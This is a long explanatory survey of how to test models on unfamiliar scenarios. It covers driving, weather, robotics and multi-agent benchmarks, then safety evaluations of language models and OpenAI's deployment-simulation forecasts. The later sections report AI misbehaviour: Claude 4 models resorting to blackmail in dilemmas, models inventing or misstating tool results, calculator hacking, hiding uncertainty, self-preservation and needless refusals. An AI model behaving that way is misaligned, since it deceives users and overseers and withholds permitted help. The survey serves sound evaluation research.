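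The naive baseline's final-position error on the unseen scenarios was 12.8 metres, nearly four times AutoBot's 3.3, even though its stability score of 0.954 makes it look like the more robust model. Its error grew by 12% and AutoBot's by 27%, but these increases were 1.4 metres for the naive model and only 0.7 for AutoBot. A percentage increase can look small when a model's error was already large. Koyun had the same problem with a reliability index that included the ratio of shifted to familiar performance. CLIP ranked as high as second out of eight on that index, despite being the weakest model on familiar data in five of six datasets. A robustness gap or ratio should therefore be reported with the actual score on shifted data.

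### Why misses rose while collisions fell

In the distractor test, the models' predictions became less accurate, but their collision rate fell, probably because deleting the distractors left fewer road users to collide with. A prediction can drift into the next lane without raising the collision rate if the test has removed the car that was there. If this explanation is right, the lower rate is not evidence of safer predictions, and a fairer count would include only road users present both before and after the deletion. The collision measure also accounts for the naive model's lead in stability. Without it, the published figures give about 0.85 for the naive model and 0.86 for AutoBot.

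Another weakness of the distractor test is that it changes two things at once, by using unusually crowded scenarios and deleting road users from them. Scoring the models on the same scenarios before the deletion would show how much of the loss comes from each change.

Stability scores can also reflect differences in scenario difficulty, as in the wheat example, because the control uses different test scenarios. The naive model predicts from a car's past movement alone, which works well on the long, straight roads that made up most of the withheld set. It therefore scored 1.194 on the road-layout axis, as if the shift had improved it. Based on the overlap that Navarro and colleagues report, about 1,000 scenarios should be in both the control's test set and the test set for any one axis. Comparing the two versions of a model on those shared scenarios would hold difficulty constant.

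Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so they are too confident in attributing all the differences to the shift. Some of the difference may come from randomness in training. When the same model was trained repeatedly on the WILDS hospital data, its accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

### Withholding extremes

Testers can apply the same method to a measured property whose extreme values matter in practice. Chemists, for example, often want molecules with more of some property than any known one. In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) estimated how common each value of a property was and withheld the molecules with the rarest values, at both ends of the range. Even the best model's average error was three times higher on these than on familiar molecules. Many models distinguished unusual molecules from familiar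 ones, but their predictions levelled off near the edge of the training range. Pretraining on large chemical datasets cut the error on familiar molecules by 12–35% but did not significantly improve predictions at the extremes.

Withholding data also shrinks the training set, which could lower the score by itself. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of the weather model FourCastNet without any periods containing cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5, and another with the strong cyclones kept but an equal amount of data removed at random. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms. The version trained with strong cyclones forecast these storms about as well as a model trained on all the data. The version trained without them predicted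 much weaker storms, but its forecasts of ordinary weather were just as good, so an average over all weather would have hidden the failure.

This experiment shows what happens when strong storms are missing from training, but it does not assess current forecasting. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that was trained on a dedicated cyclone database and predicts storm intensity better than specialised models.

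A record event in one region is also not necessarily extreme for a global model, which may have learned from similar events elsewhere. In April 2024, Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. Two AI models still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) conclude that the models had probably learned from similar storms in other regions, and report no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker ones.

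*MOOD* (2026), a study of materials, withheld crystals with high symmetry in one of its splits, yet in several settings these crystals were closer to the average of the familiar data than a random sample was. A tester should therefore plot both parts of a split, on the chosen axis and on a few others, before calling one of them shifted.

### Splits by time and place, and how they leak

Splitting recorded data by time imitates release, because a released model runs on data recorded after its training data. The WILDS satellite dataset also leaves a gap between its training and test periods, using images from 2013 to 2015 for validation and images from 2016 onwards for testing. But later recordings can still come from the same places. Several driving datasets keep each recorded drive within one part of the split, but drives in different parts can cover the same roads. *Localization Is All You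 Evaluate* (2023) found that about 42% of test samples in one of these datasets, Argoverse 2, lay within five metres of a training sample.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how overlap between training and test locations affects scores. In the driving benchmark NAVSIMv1, 89.6% of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They made a new split by assigning whole districts of each city to training, validation or testing, while spreading roundabouts, motorways and drop-off zones across all three. This reduced the overlap to 0.2% of test scenes. They then trained models separately on the old and new splits and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on.

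The three models with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when trained on the new split. A model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For the model with the largest loss, the difference was 6.9 points at spots that a training drive from the old split had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. Two of the models trained on the old split drew stretches of road that no camera could see. If Poh and colleagues had scored each version only on its own test set, the losses would have appeared to be only 0.3 to 2.1 points, because the two test sets contain different mixtures of cities.

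The evidence is mixed. Another team removed Pittsburgh from training and found no drop in one model's score on a test that partly uses computer-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated this with two other models on recorded scenes, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The old split, which lets a model benefit from remembering a place, may still be the more realistic one for a robotaxi that will only drive on streets its developer has already recorded, but it is a poor guide to how the car would do in a new city.

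Medical data can leak similarly through *shared patients*. The WILDS hospital dataset has 455,954 patches from only 50 slides, or about 9,000 per slide. If a developer splits the patches at random, nearly every test patch comes from a slide that also appears in training, and the model can score well by recognising the slide. Developers can prevent this by assigning all of a patient's data to either training or test. Koyun split patches at random within each hospital, because separating the slides would have left some parts with almost no tumours and others with 83%. This could inflate the scores on familiar hospitals but not those on new ones, so a robustness gap calculated from them would look too large.

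*Near-duplicates*, such as successive video frames or copies of a message sent to several people, are a more general form of the problem. An exact-match search won't find them all. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) splits pathology data by dissimilarity so that the test images are not redundant copies of the training images.

*Preprocessing* can also leak information from the test data into training, even when the split itself is clean. If a developer standardises the colours of tissue images using an average over all five hospitals, the withheld hospital influences the training data, which a future customer's hospital could not do. Selecting from several thousand blood measurements by checking which ones correlate with the disease in the full dataset is worse, because the test patients' diagnoses then help to build the model. Developers should split the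 data first and calculate everything else from the training part alone.

### What nobody recorded

A new split can make a rare situation more prominent, but it can't add one that the dataset lacks. If the six clinics' calendars never failed while the developer was collecting messages, no split of those messages can test a calendar failure. Other situations are present but impossible to find because nobody labelled them. Navarro and colleagues note that datasets of vehicle movements generally don't include the weather or time of day, so a tester could not withhold the rainy nights even if the data contained many.

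Recordings are also fixed. If a model under test brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind it continues as recorded, because its driver was responding to the original driver. Testers can therefore use a recorded scene to judge whether a model's next move was sensible, but not to learn how other drivers would have reacted to it.

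## Building scenarios by alteration, generation and simulation

Testers can create situations that are missing from recorded data, such as a calendar failure at the clinic. They can replay an old booking request with the assistant connected to a copy of the calendar that returns yesterday's data. Simulation also allows responses that a fixed recording cannot, such as a driver braking when the car ahead brakes. But a scenario that testers create may be impossible to solve or have the wrong official answer, in which case failing it is no evidence against a model.

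### Changing one thing at a time

A *matched pair* is two scenarios that are identical except for the change under test. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, a driving simulator widely used in research. Both routes in a pair cover the same stretch of road, about 220 metres long, with the same traffic. For example, a pedestrian might step into the road on the familiar route, as in CARLA's standard scenarios, while a zebra or a crocodile does so on the shifted route.

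The 17 classes of shift fall into four groups. The last column below gives the average relative change in a combined score for the four models that did best on familiar routes. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score.

| What the shift tests | Classes | Example | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring harmless things | 5 | Roadworks in the opposite lane | −4% |
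| Braking for unfamiliar things | 5 | A car ahead that brakes without brake lights | −7% |
| Steering around unfamiliar things | 3 | A car parked at an odd angle | −34% |
| Actions that are rare in training | 4 | Waiting at a completely blocked road | −54% |

The team tested seven learned models and an expert program with hand-written rules. PlanT 2.0 and the expert get the positions of objects directly from the simulator. The other models use cameras, and TransFuser++ also has lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.

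| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on shifted routes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 |

The average gap for the seven learned models is 15 points. Gerstenecker and colleagues report 22.8% because they divide each gap by the model's score on familiar scenarios. The three weakest models have the smallest gaps, since their scores had less room to fall.

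Individual pairs exposed shortcuts, cues that work in training but fail elsewhere. PlanT 2.0 had a perfect score on the standard roadworks scenario but scored zero when the testers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ did poorly on the standard version and scored zero without the sign. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox that was not in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone often would.

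In another class, a wall blocks the whole road, usually with a large picture of a road printed on it. The scores of all four stronger models fell from about 100 to zero. The picture fooled some of the models with cameras, but it can't explain the failure of PlanT 2.0, which receives no images. When pedestrians were walking along the road, SimLingo collided with them in 87% of cases, and its text output often described a car or cyclist that did not exist.

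The largest drop in the table is also the hardest to interpret. In three of the four classes that require rare actions, including the wall, the familiar route contains no event, so the car only has to follow the road. The two routes therefore differ in whether there is a hazard as well as in what it looks like. A better comparison for the wall would be a familiar obstacle that also fills the road, but CARLA's standard training scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can get past. A familiar route with no event works well for testing harmless additions, because the car should do the same thing on both routes. Pairing routes also has a statistical advantage, explained in a later section.

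### Graded changes and changes partway through

A single altered version of a test input can show that a model fails, but not how much change the model can tolerate. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019, set the pattern for graded tests. It applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. A tester can plot accuracy against severity to see whether accuracy drops within the operating range.

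Robots must also cope with changes that happen while they work. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) builds on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting cream cheese in a basket. Many robot policies, the models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, now score near the maximum on LIBERO. The new suite adds 22 *static shifts*, which are in place before the robot starts, and 20 *runtime interventions*, which happen during the task. For example, a basket might start in an unusual place, or move after the robot has picked up the cheese. The size of each change is fixed for each task, so the results don't form a curve like those from ImageNet-C.

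The researchers tested 17 policies on eight of the tasks. Success rates on the unchanged tasks ranged from 64% to 98%. They fell by an average of 32 percentage points under static shifts and 26.5 under runtime interventions. FastWAM had a higher success rate than π0.5 on the unchanged tasks (97.8% versus 93.3%) but a lower one under runtime interventions (70.1% versus 73.8%). The most damaging static shift altered the timing of control, for instance by adding a fixed delay. Under this shift, 15 policies succeeded in 5% of runs or fewer, while the other two succeeded in 72% and 87%.

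Rewording the instruction did little harm to most policies, but this is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because policies also made almost the same movements when the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless text. A policy that ignores its instructions will pass any test of rewording, so testers need changes that should alter the model's behaviour as well as changes that shouldn't. For the clinic's assistant, they could reword a request for Tuesday in one scenario and change the day to Thursday in another.

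The same kind of change can have different effects before and during a task. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of runs when the container was in a new position from the start, but only 29% when it moved partway through. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6% of runs when the change was there from the start and 61% when it came partway through. The two camera changes are not equally severe, because the first lasts for the whole run, while the second starts later and may be temporary.

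In another experiment, the researchers froze the camera image for part of the run, starting just before the change. When an obstacle appeared in the robot's path, four of the five policies did better with the frozen image. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 50% of these runs with the frozen image and 9% with a working camera. Seeing the obstacle may have disrupted the policies more than the obstacle itself did.

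### Scenes from a program

Building scenarios by hand is slow when a tester needs hundreds of them. Fremont, Kim and colleagues, in *Scenic*, describe a language in which a short program defines a whole family of scenes and how likely each one is. In simplified form, a program for badly parked vehicles might look like this:

```
hour    = any time between 0:00 and 24:00
weather = rain with probability 0.3, otherwise clear
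vehicle = van with probability 0.2, otherwise small car
spot    = random point on the kerb within the camera's view
angle   = 10 to 20 degrees, to the left or right

place vehicle 0.5 m from spot, turned by angle from the road
require: vehicle does not overlap anything else
require: vehicle is visible to the camera
```

To make one scene, the computer draws a value for each random quantity and checks the requirements. If any requirement fails, it discards the scene and starts again, a method called *rejection sampling*. If one draw in 200 meets the requirements, a scene takes 200 draws on average. The Scenic team's programs needed at most several hundred draws per scene, which took a few seconds.

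Rejecting draws can change the mix of scenes. Suppose a program draws 80 small cars and 20 vans. If every car fits its spot but half the vans overlap something and are rejected, 80 cars and 10 vans remain, and the share of vans falls from 20% to 11%. Testers should therefore count how often each condition appears in the finished suite.

Fremont and colleagues trained a car detector on 4,000 images from general programs, then fixed the time and weather to make two test sets, one at noon in sunshine and one at midnight in rain. Precision, the share of the detector's reported cars that were correct, was 85.7% on the first and 72.8% on the second. Recall, the share of real cars that it found, hardly changed, at 94.3% and 92.8%, so the main difference at midnight in rain was that the detector reported more cars that were not there.

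A program can also search for failures by choosing new scenes that resemble those where the system failed before. This finds more faults for the same computing time, but the share of failures among those scenes no longer estimates how often the system would fail in use. Some languages for describing scenarios are made specifically for driving, such as OpenSCENARIO DSL, which *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses.

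Developers can also train on generated scenes, but a model may memorise them if there are too few. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* using Procgen, 16 simple video games whose levels come from a program. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on those they had trained on, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, agents that always met the training levels in the same order became competent at the first several levels in most games, but randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

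Procgen's new levels come from the same program as its training levels, so they follow the same distribution. Agents can still need up to 10,000 training levels to handle them, so adding fifty generated calendar failures to the training data may not be enough to teach a model to handle calendar failures. Running the generator again doesn't produce a shifted test either. To create one, the tester has to withhold part of what the program can produce from training, such as all vans or all angles above 15 degrees, or write a new program that the developers haven't used.

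### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together can come to depend on one another's behaviour. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a DeepMind suite that tests for this by placing agents with unfamiliar ones. Each scenario combines a *substrate* (the physical world and its rules) with a *background population* of other agents. The agents under test may train in the substrate without limit, but they never encounter the background population before the test.

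To make a background agent, the designers first decide how it should behave. They then train it with rewards for that behaviour and watch it for 10 to 30 episodes to check that it behaves as intended. In one game, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless someone cleans the river. One of the background agents cleans only if other players are cleaning. An agent that has learned to leave the cleaning to others will do badly alongside it.

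In *resident* mode the agents under test are the majority, and in *visitor* mode they are the minority. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a driverless-car maker that may not know whether its cars will be a few among many human drivers or most of the traffic. A third mode fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

The main measure is the average reward R of the agents under test, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

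score = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst).

An agent that acts at random usually gets the worst result, and an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario usually gets the best. Testers can also record the background agents' rewards to see whether the agents being tested did well at their expense.

Agents that scored well in training did not always score well with agents they had not trained with. In two of the games, some agents trained to maximise the group's total reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own, but much worse in the test scenarios. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so uncooperative ones could exploit them. Selfish training is not always safer, though, because in the river-cleaning game only agents trained for the group did significantly better than chance.

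*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models in a public contest. Entrants developed agents on published scenarios, and the organisers ranked the agents on held-out ones. Some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The contest varied the situation as well as the partners, so a low score is harder to attribute to the partners alone.

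The clinic could build its own background population from a few simple programs. One might cancel every booking a minute after making it, and another might keep proposing times that the assistant has already refused.

### Checking the scenarios themselves

Before counting a failure against a model, the tester needs to know that success was possible. The direct way to find out is to measure how often a reference, either a competent person or a reliable program, succeeds on every scenario in the suite. The rule-based expert in Fail2Drive succeeded on 95.3% of the shifted routes, so almost all of them are solvable. But the expert reads object positions from the simulator, so its success doesn't prove that a camera could have picked up the hazard in time. To check that, a person should attempt the route using only the camera images. A scenario that the reference fails needs inspection, but it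 may still be solvable. In Melting Pot, for example, some exploiters, which had trained on the test itself, scored below ordinary agents.

For LIBERO-Pro2.0, reviewers watched almost 20,000 recorded attempts over six rounds, then corrected or removed invalid tasks. They approved 1,648 altered tasks, which appear to contain one change each, since applying 42 changes to 40 tasks would give 1,680 before any removals. The researchers also tested five policies on combinations of changes. When they altered both the object's colour and how it fits into its container, the policies' success rates were 9–13%, compared with the 63–87% that their scores on each change alone would predict if the two effects were independent.

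The combination may simply have made seven of the eight tasks impossible, though the researchers treat the result as a collapse in robustness. All five policies scored close to 12.5%, or one in eight, and two other combinations that included the altered fit gave nearly the same result. Results for each task, together with a reference policy's results on the same combinations, would settle the matter.

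A tester also has to check that the official answer is still correct after the change. Random spelling mistakes could turn "Tues" into "Thurs", and the assistant would then be right to book the wrong day. To measure how often this happens, two people who haven't seen the original can each answer a sample of the altered versions. The tester then reports how often they agree with each other and with the official answer. In driving tests, the scoring rule needs checking too. When Gerstenecker and colleagues covered parts of stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA penalises, so the increase is not evidence that the car drove through the junction without stopping.

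Simulation results still need to be checked against the real world. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated 1,294 versions of a right turn in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing. They counted a version as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of them. They then reproduced seven versions on a test track with a real car and a dummy. The two that had been unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 real runs, including one collision. The five that had been safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 real runs. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator.

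The most useful measures of realism for a release test are the share of simulated failures that recur on the track and the share of simulated passes that hold there. The figures here are rough because they come from so few runs of hand-picked versions. More runs would have been expensive, since about eight people needed a full day to set up the track and complete around 25. Such comparisons are especially important where simulated tests count towards approving a vehicle, which a later section covers.

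The team also compared the real and simulated paths by repeating four of the track runs in the simulator, five times each, using the timings measured on the track. The real and simulated paths differed by 0.9 to 1.4 on average, on a scale where a constant error of one metre or one second counts as 1. Repeats of the same simulation differed by only 0.2 to 0.4, so random variation between runs can't account for most of the mismatch.

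An easier test for altered text is to mix equal numbers of altered and real messages and ask the clinic's receptionists to pick out the fakes. If they are right about half the time, the altered messages are realistic enough to fool people who read such messages every day. A matched pair also offers some protection when real-world tests are impossible. If a model drives the familiar route well in the simulator, the overall crudeness of the graphics can't explain why it fails on the shifted one. But the new object might still look wrong, and a model that ignores a badly drawn pig might brake for a real one.

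## Testing the behaviour of language models in unfamiliar situations

In a driving simulator, testers vary a limited number of conditions, such as weather and road type, and everyone agrees that the car should stop for a pedestrian. Testers can't list all the conditions in which a general language model will be used, because it accepts anything a person can type and may have dozens of tools. The same message also often has several acceptable replies. Many tests of language models therefore cover how often and in what ways a model misbehaves, as well as how many tasks it gets right.

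Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which gives advice based on the company's own experience, distinguishes safety evaluations from capability tests. In a safety evaluation, testers judge whether the model's answer makes harm more or less likely, and how serious the harm could be. The request may be openly harmful, or innocent but risky, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The guidance also notes that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that people designed.

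Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes asking what researchers measured when they tested a language model in unfamiliar situations, and which claims that measurement supports. If a model refuses to blackmail anyone in 500 written dilemmas, the researchers have measured its replies to 500 texts. Those replies are weak evidence about how it would behave after a month of running a company's email.

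A model can also fail by being too cautious. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks test designers to define passes and fails precisely, and to count needless refusals as failures along with harmful replies. If the clinic's appointment assistant sent every message to a nurse, it would never miss a heart attack, but the clinic would have no use for it. Because a language model may answer the same message differently on different runs, testers should run each scenario several times and report how often the model passes.

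### Where the scenarios come from

Many scenarios are *written dilemmas*, like those in which Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. The writer sets up a situation in which a harmful action would help the model reach its goal. This is the easiest way to test for a specific severe behaviour, and the writer can change a single detail to make a matched pair of scenarios. But dilemmas cover only what their writers thought of, and they can look contrived, for example when a compromising email arrives just when the model could use it.

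In an *automated audit*, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the environment for the model under test, including any tool results, and another model or a person grades the conversation. Anthropic's tool Petri generates such conversations to look for deception, cooperation with misuse, resistance to oversight and self-preservation. Unlike a fixed script, an auditor model can follow up a suspicious reply over many turns. The drawback is that no two models under test face quite the same conversation.

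*Long agent tasks* test what a model does when a warning, a restriction or an obstacle appears partway through its work. OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents and built tests from the failures it had seen. It found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, and it recommends that tests match the mix and length of tasks in real use.

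The remaining source of test scenarios is *replayed real use*, in which a new model continues conversations that people had with an older one. These conversations include ordinary requests that no test writer would think of, but few severe ones.

### Checking the grader against people

Testers can't read 100,000 replies themselves, so they usually have a language model grade them using a written rule. Before relying on its grades, they should have two people independently grade the same sample under the same rule. If the two often disagree, the rule needs rewriting. Otherwise, the testers can compare the model's grades with the human ones.

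Rare behaviour makes this comparison harder. Suppose the clinic wants to know how often its assistant tells patients that an appointment is booked when the booking has failed. In an invented run of 100,000 replies, the grader flags 300. People read 100 of the flagged replies and confirm 60, which suggests about 180 of the 300 are real cases. They also read 1,000 of the 99,700 unflagged replies and find one case, which suggests the grader missed about 100. The estimated total is 280, close to the grader's 300, even though two in five of its flags were wrong. The estimate is very uncertain, because finding one case in 1,000 is compatible with anything from about 3 to 550 missed cases among all the unflagged replies.

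The usual measure, percentage agreement, would be useless here. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with people on about 99.7% of replies.

Graders may also favour models related to them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models made by four companies, including OpenAI. When they replaced the judge with another OpenAI model, o3, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. This suggests the ranking doesn't depend on one judge, but both judges could favour OpenAI's models. A judge from another company, or a sample graded by people, would be a better test for this bias.

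### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI uses replayed conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes five steps in this method.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and delete the rest.
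2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze the grader's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

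If the grader finds invented tool results in 30 of 100,000 regenerated replies, for example, the forecast for that behaviour is 30 per 100,000.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify users. Graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The team excluded business customers' conversations, API use, the Codex coding agent and any conversation with an attached file, so the results apply to a filtered part of ordinary chat.

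Replay shares a limitation with recorded driving. The earlier replies in each prefix came from the old model, and the user was responding to those. With a different model, the conversation might never have reached that point, so the method tests only the next reply. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but in early experiments this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

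### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. Across three releases, 13 rates of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases, and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six errors from the Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so they couldn't reveal any change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

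Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. The published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The table gives five of those categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

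| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast that the rate of this behaviour would fall sharply, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate.

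To compare methods overall, the team scored each forecast p against the K flagged replies among N real ones, using

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where a lower score is better. The simulation beat the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so there was no overall gain. The average depends heavily on a few common categories. Without the stated-but-doubted facts in the table, the simulation would have come out ahead.

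OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares a simulation's forecasts with a forecast of no change. The simulation did better, measured by the ratio between forecast and actual rates, in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The paper emphasises the first group because large changes matter most for a release. But that group can't be identified before release, and a forecast of no change is necessarily wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every category in it.

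The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation. The March forecasts did not significantly outperform either of the simpler methods. They are the fairest guide to what a release team would have had, because the April forecasts were registered after the release.

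A forecast can also match the rate measured after release when both are wrong. The same grader produces both numbers, so if it misses half of all harassment before release, it will probably miss half afterwards. Only comparing the grader's judgements with people's can reveal the error.

The evidence is weaker for behaviour that nobody had listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated audit was only run later, but it would have found the behaviour before release. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. From this the team concludes, with 95% confidence, that no new type of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a type that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and calculator hacking is a weak test of that assumption because it is only one behaviour and a relatively common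 one.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation differs from the real service. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

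The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from the simulation. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the simulation must therefore have contributed a factor of at least eight (21 divided by 2.5). The team suspects the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software it used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will do. However, the 2.5-fold figure comes from two similar models, and a release that adds a major new tool could change people's requests much more.

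A full breakdown is possible only after release, but a developer can check the simulation earlier by replaying the *current* model on its own conversations, where the real rates are known. If the simulated rate for some behaviour is far from the real rate, the forecast for the candidate deserves little weight.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on things outside the conversation. To replay an old booking request properly, a clinic would need its calendar as it stood when the request was made. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems is dangerous because it could do the damage the test is meant to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions an incident in which an AI system failed to behave as intended during the institute's testing.

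OpenAI instead had a second model simulate the tool results. It used about 120,000 sessions in which employees had worked with its coding agent. The second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. A third model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI also found that the misbehaviour rates in replayed GPT-5.4 sessions were close to those in real ones. This result is more relevant because a replay has to reproduce the rate of misbehaviour, whether or not a judge can tell it from a real session.

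### Public conversations for outside testers

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without names. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use.

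Forecasts from WildChat for three GPT-5-series models were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts identified which of two models misbehaved less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not to choose reliably between two similar models.

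The WildChat conversations were also varied enough to bring out a problem that did not exist when people wrote them. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at about the same rate on these conversations as in real use.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, and some judgements seem to need it, such as whether a model hid its uncertainty. Without the reasoning, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

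WildChat was much worse for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, where the raw multiplicative errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. A few thousand of the clinic's own old messages would probably be a better source, if patients' privacy is protected and the calendar can be reconstructed.

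### Rare and severe failures

If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have ten such failures daily. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses targeted tests for rare, severe risks.

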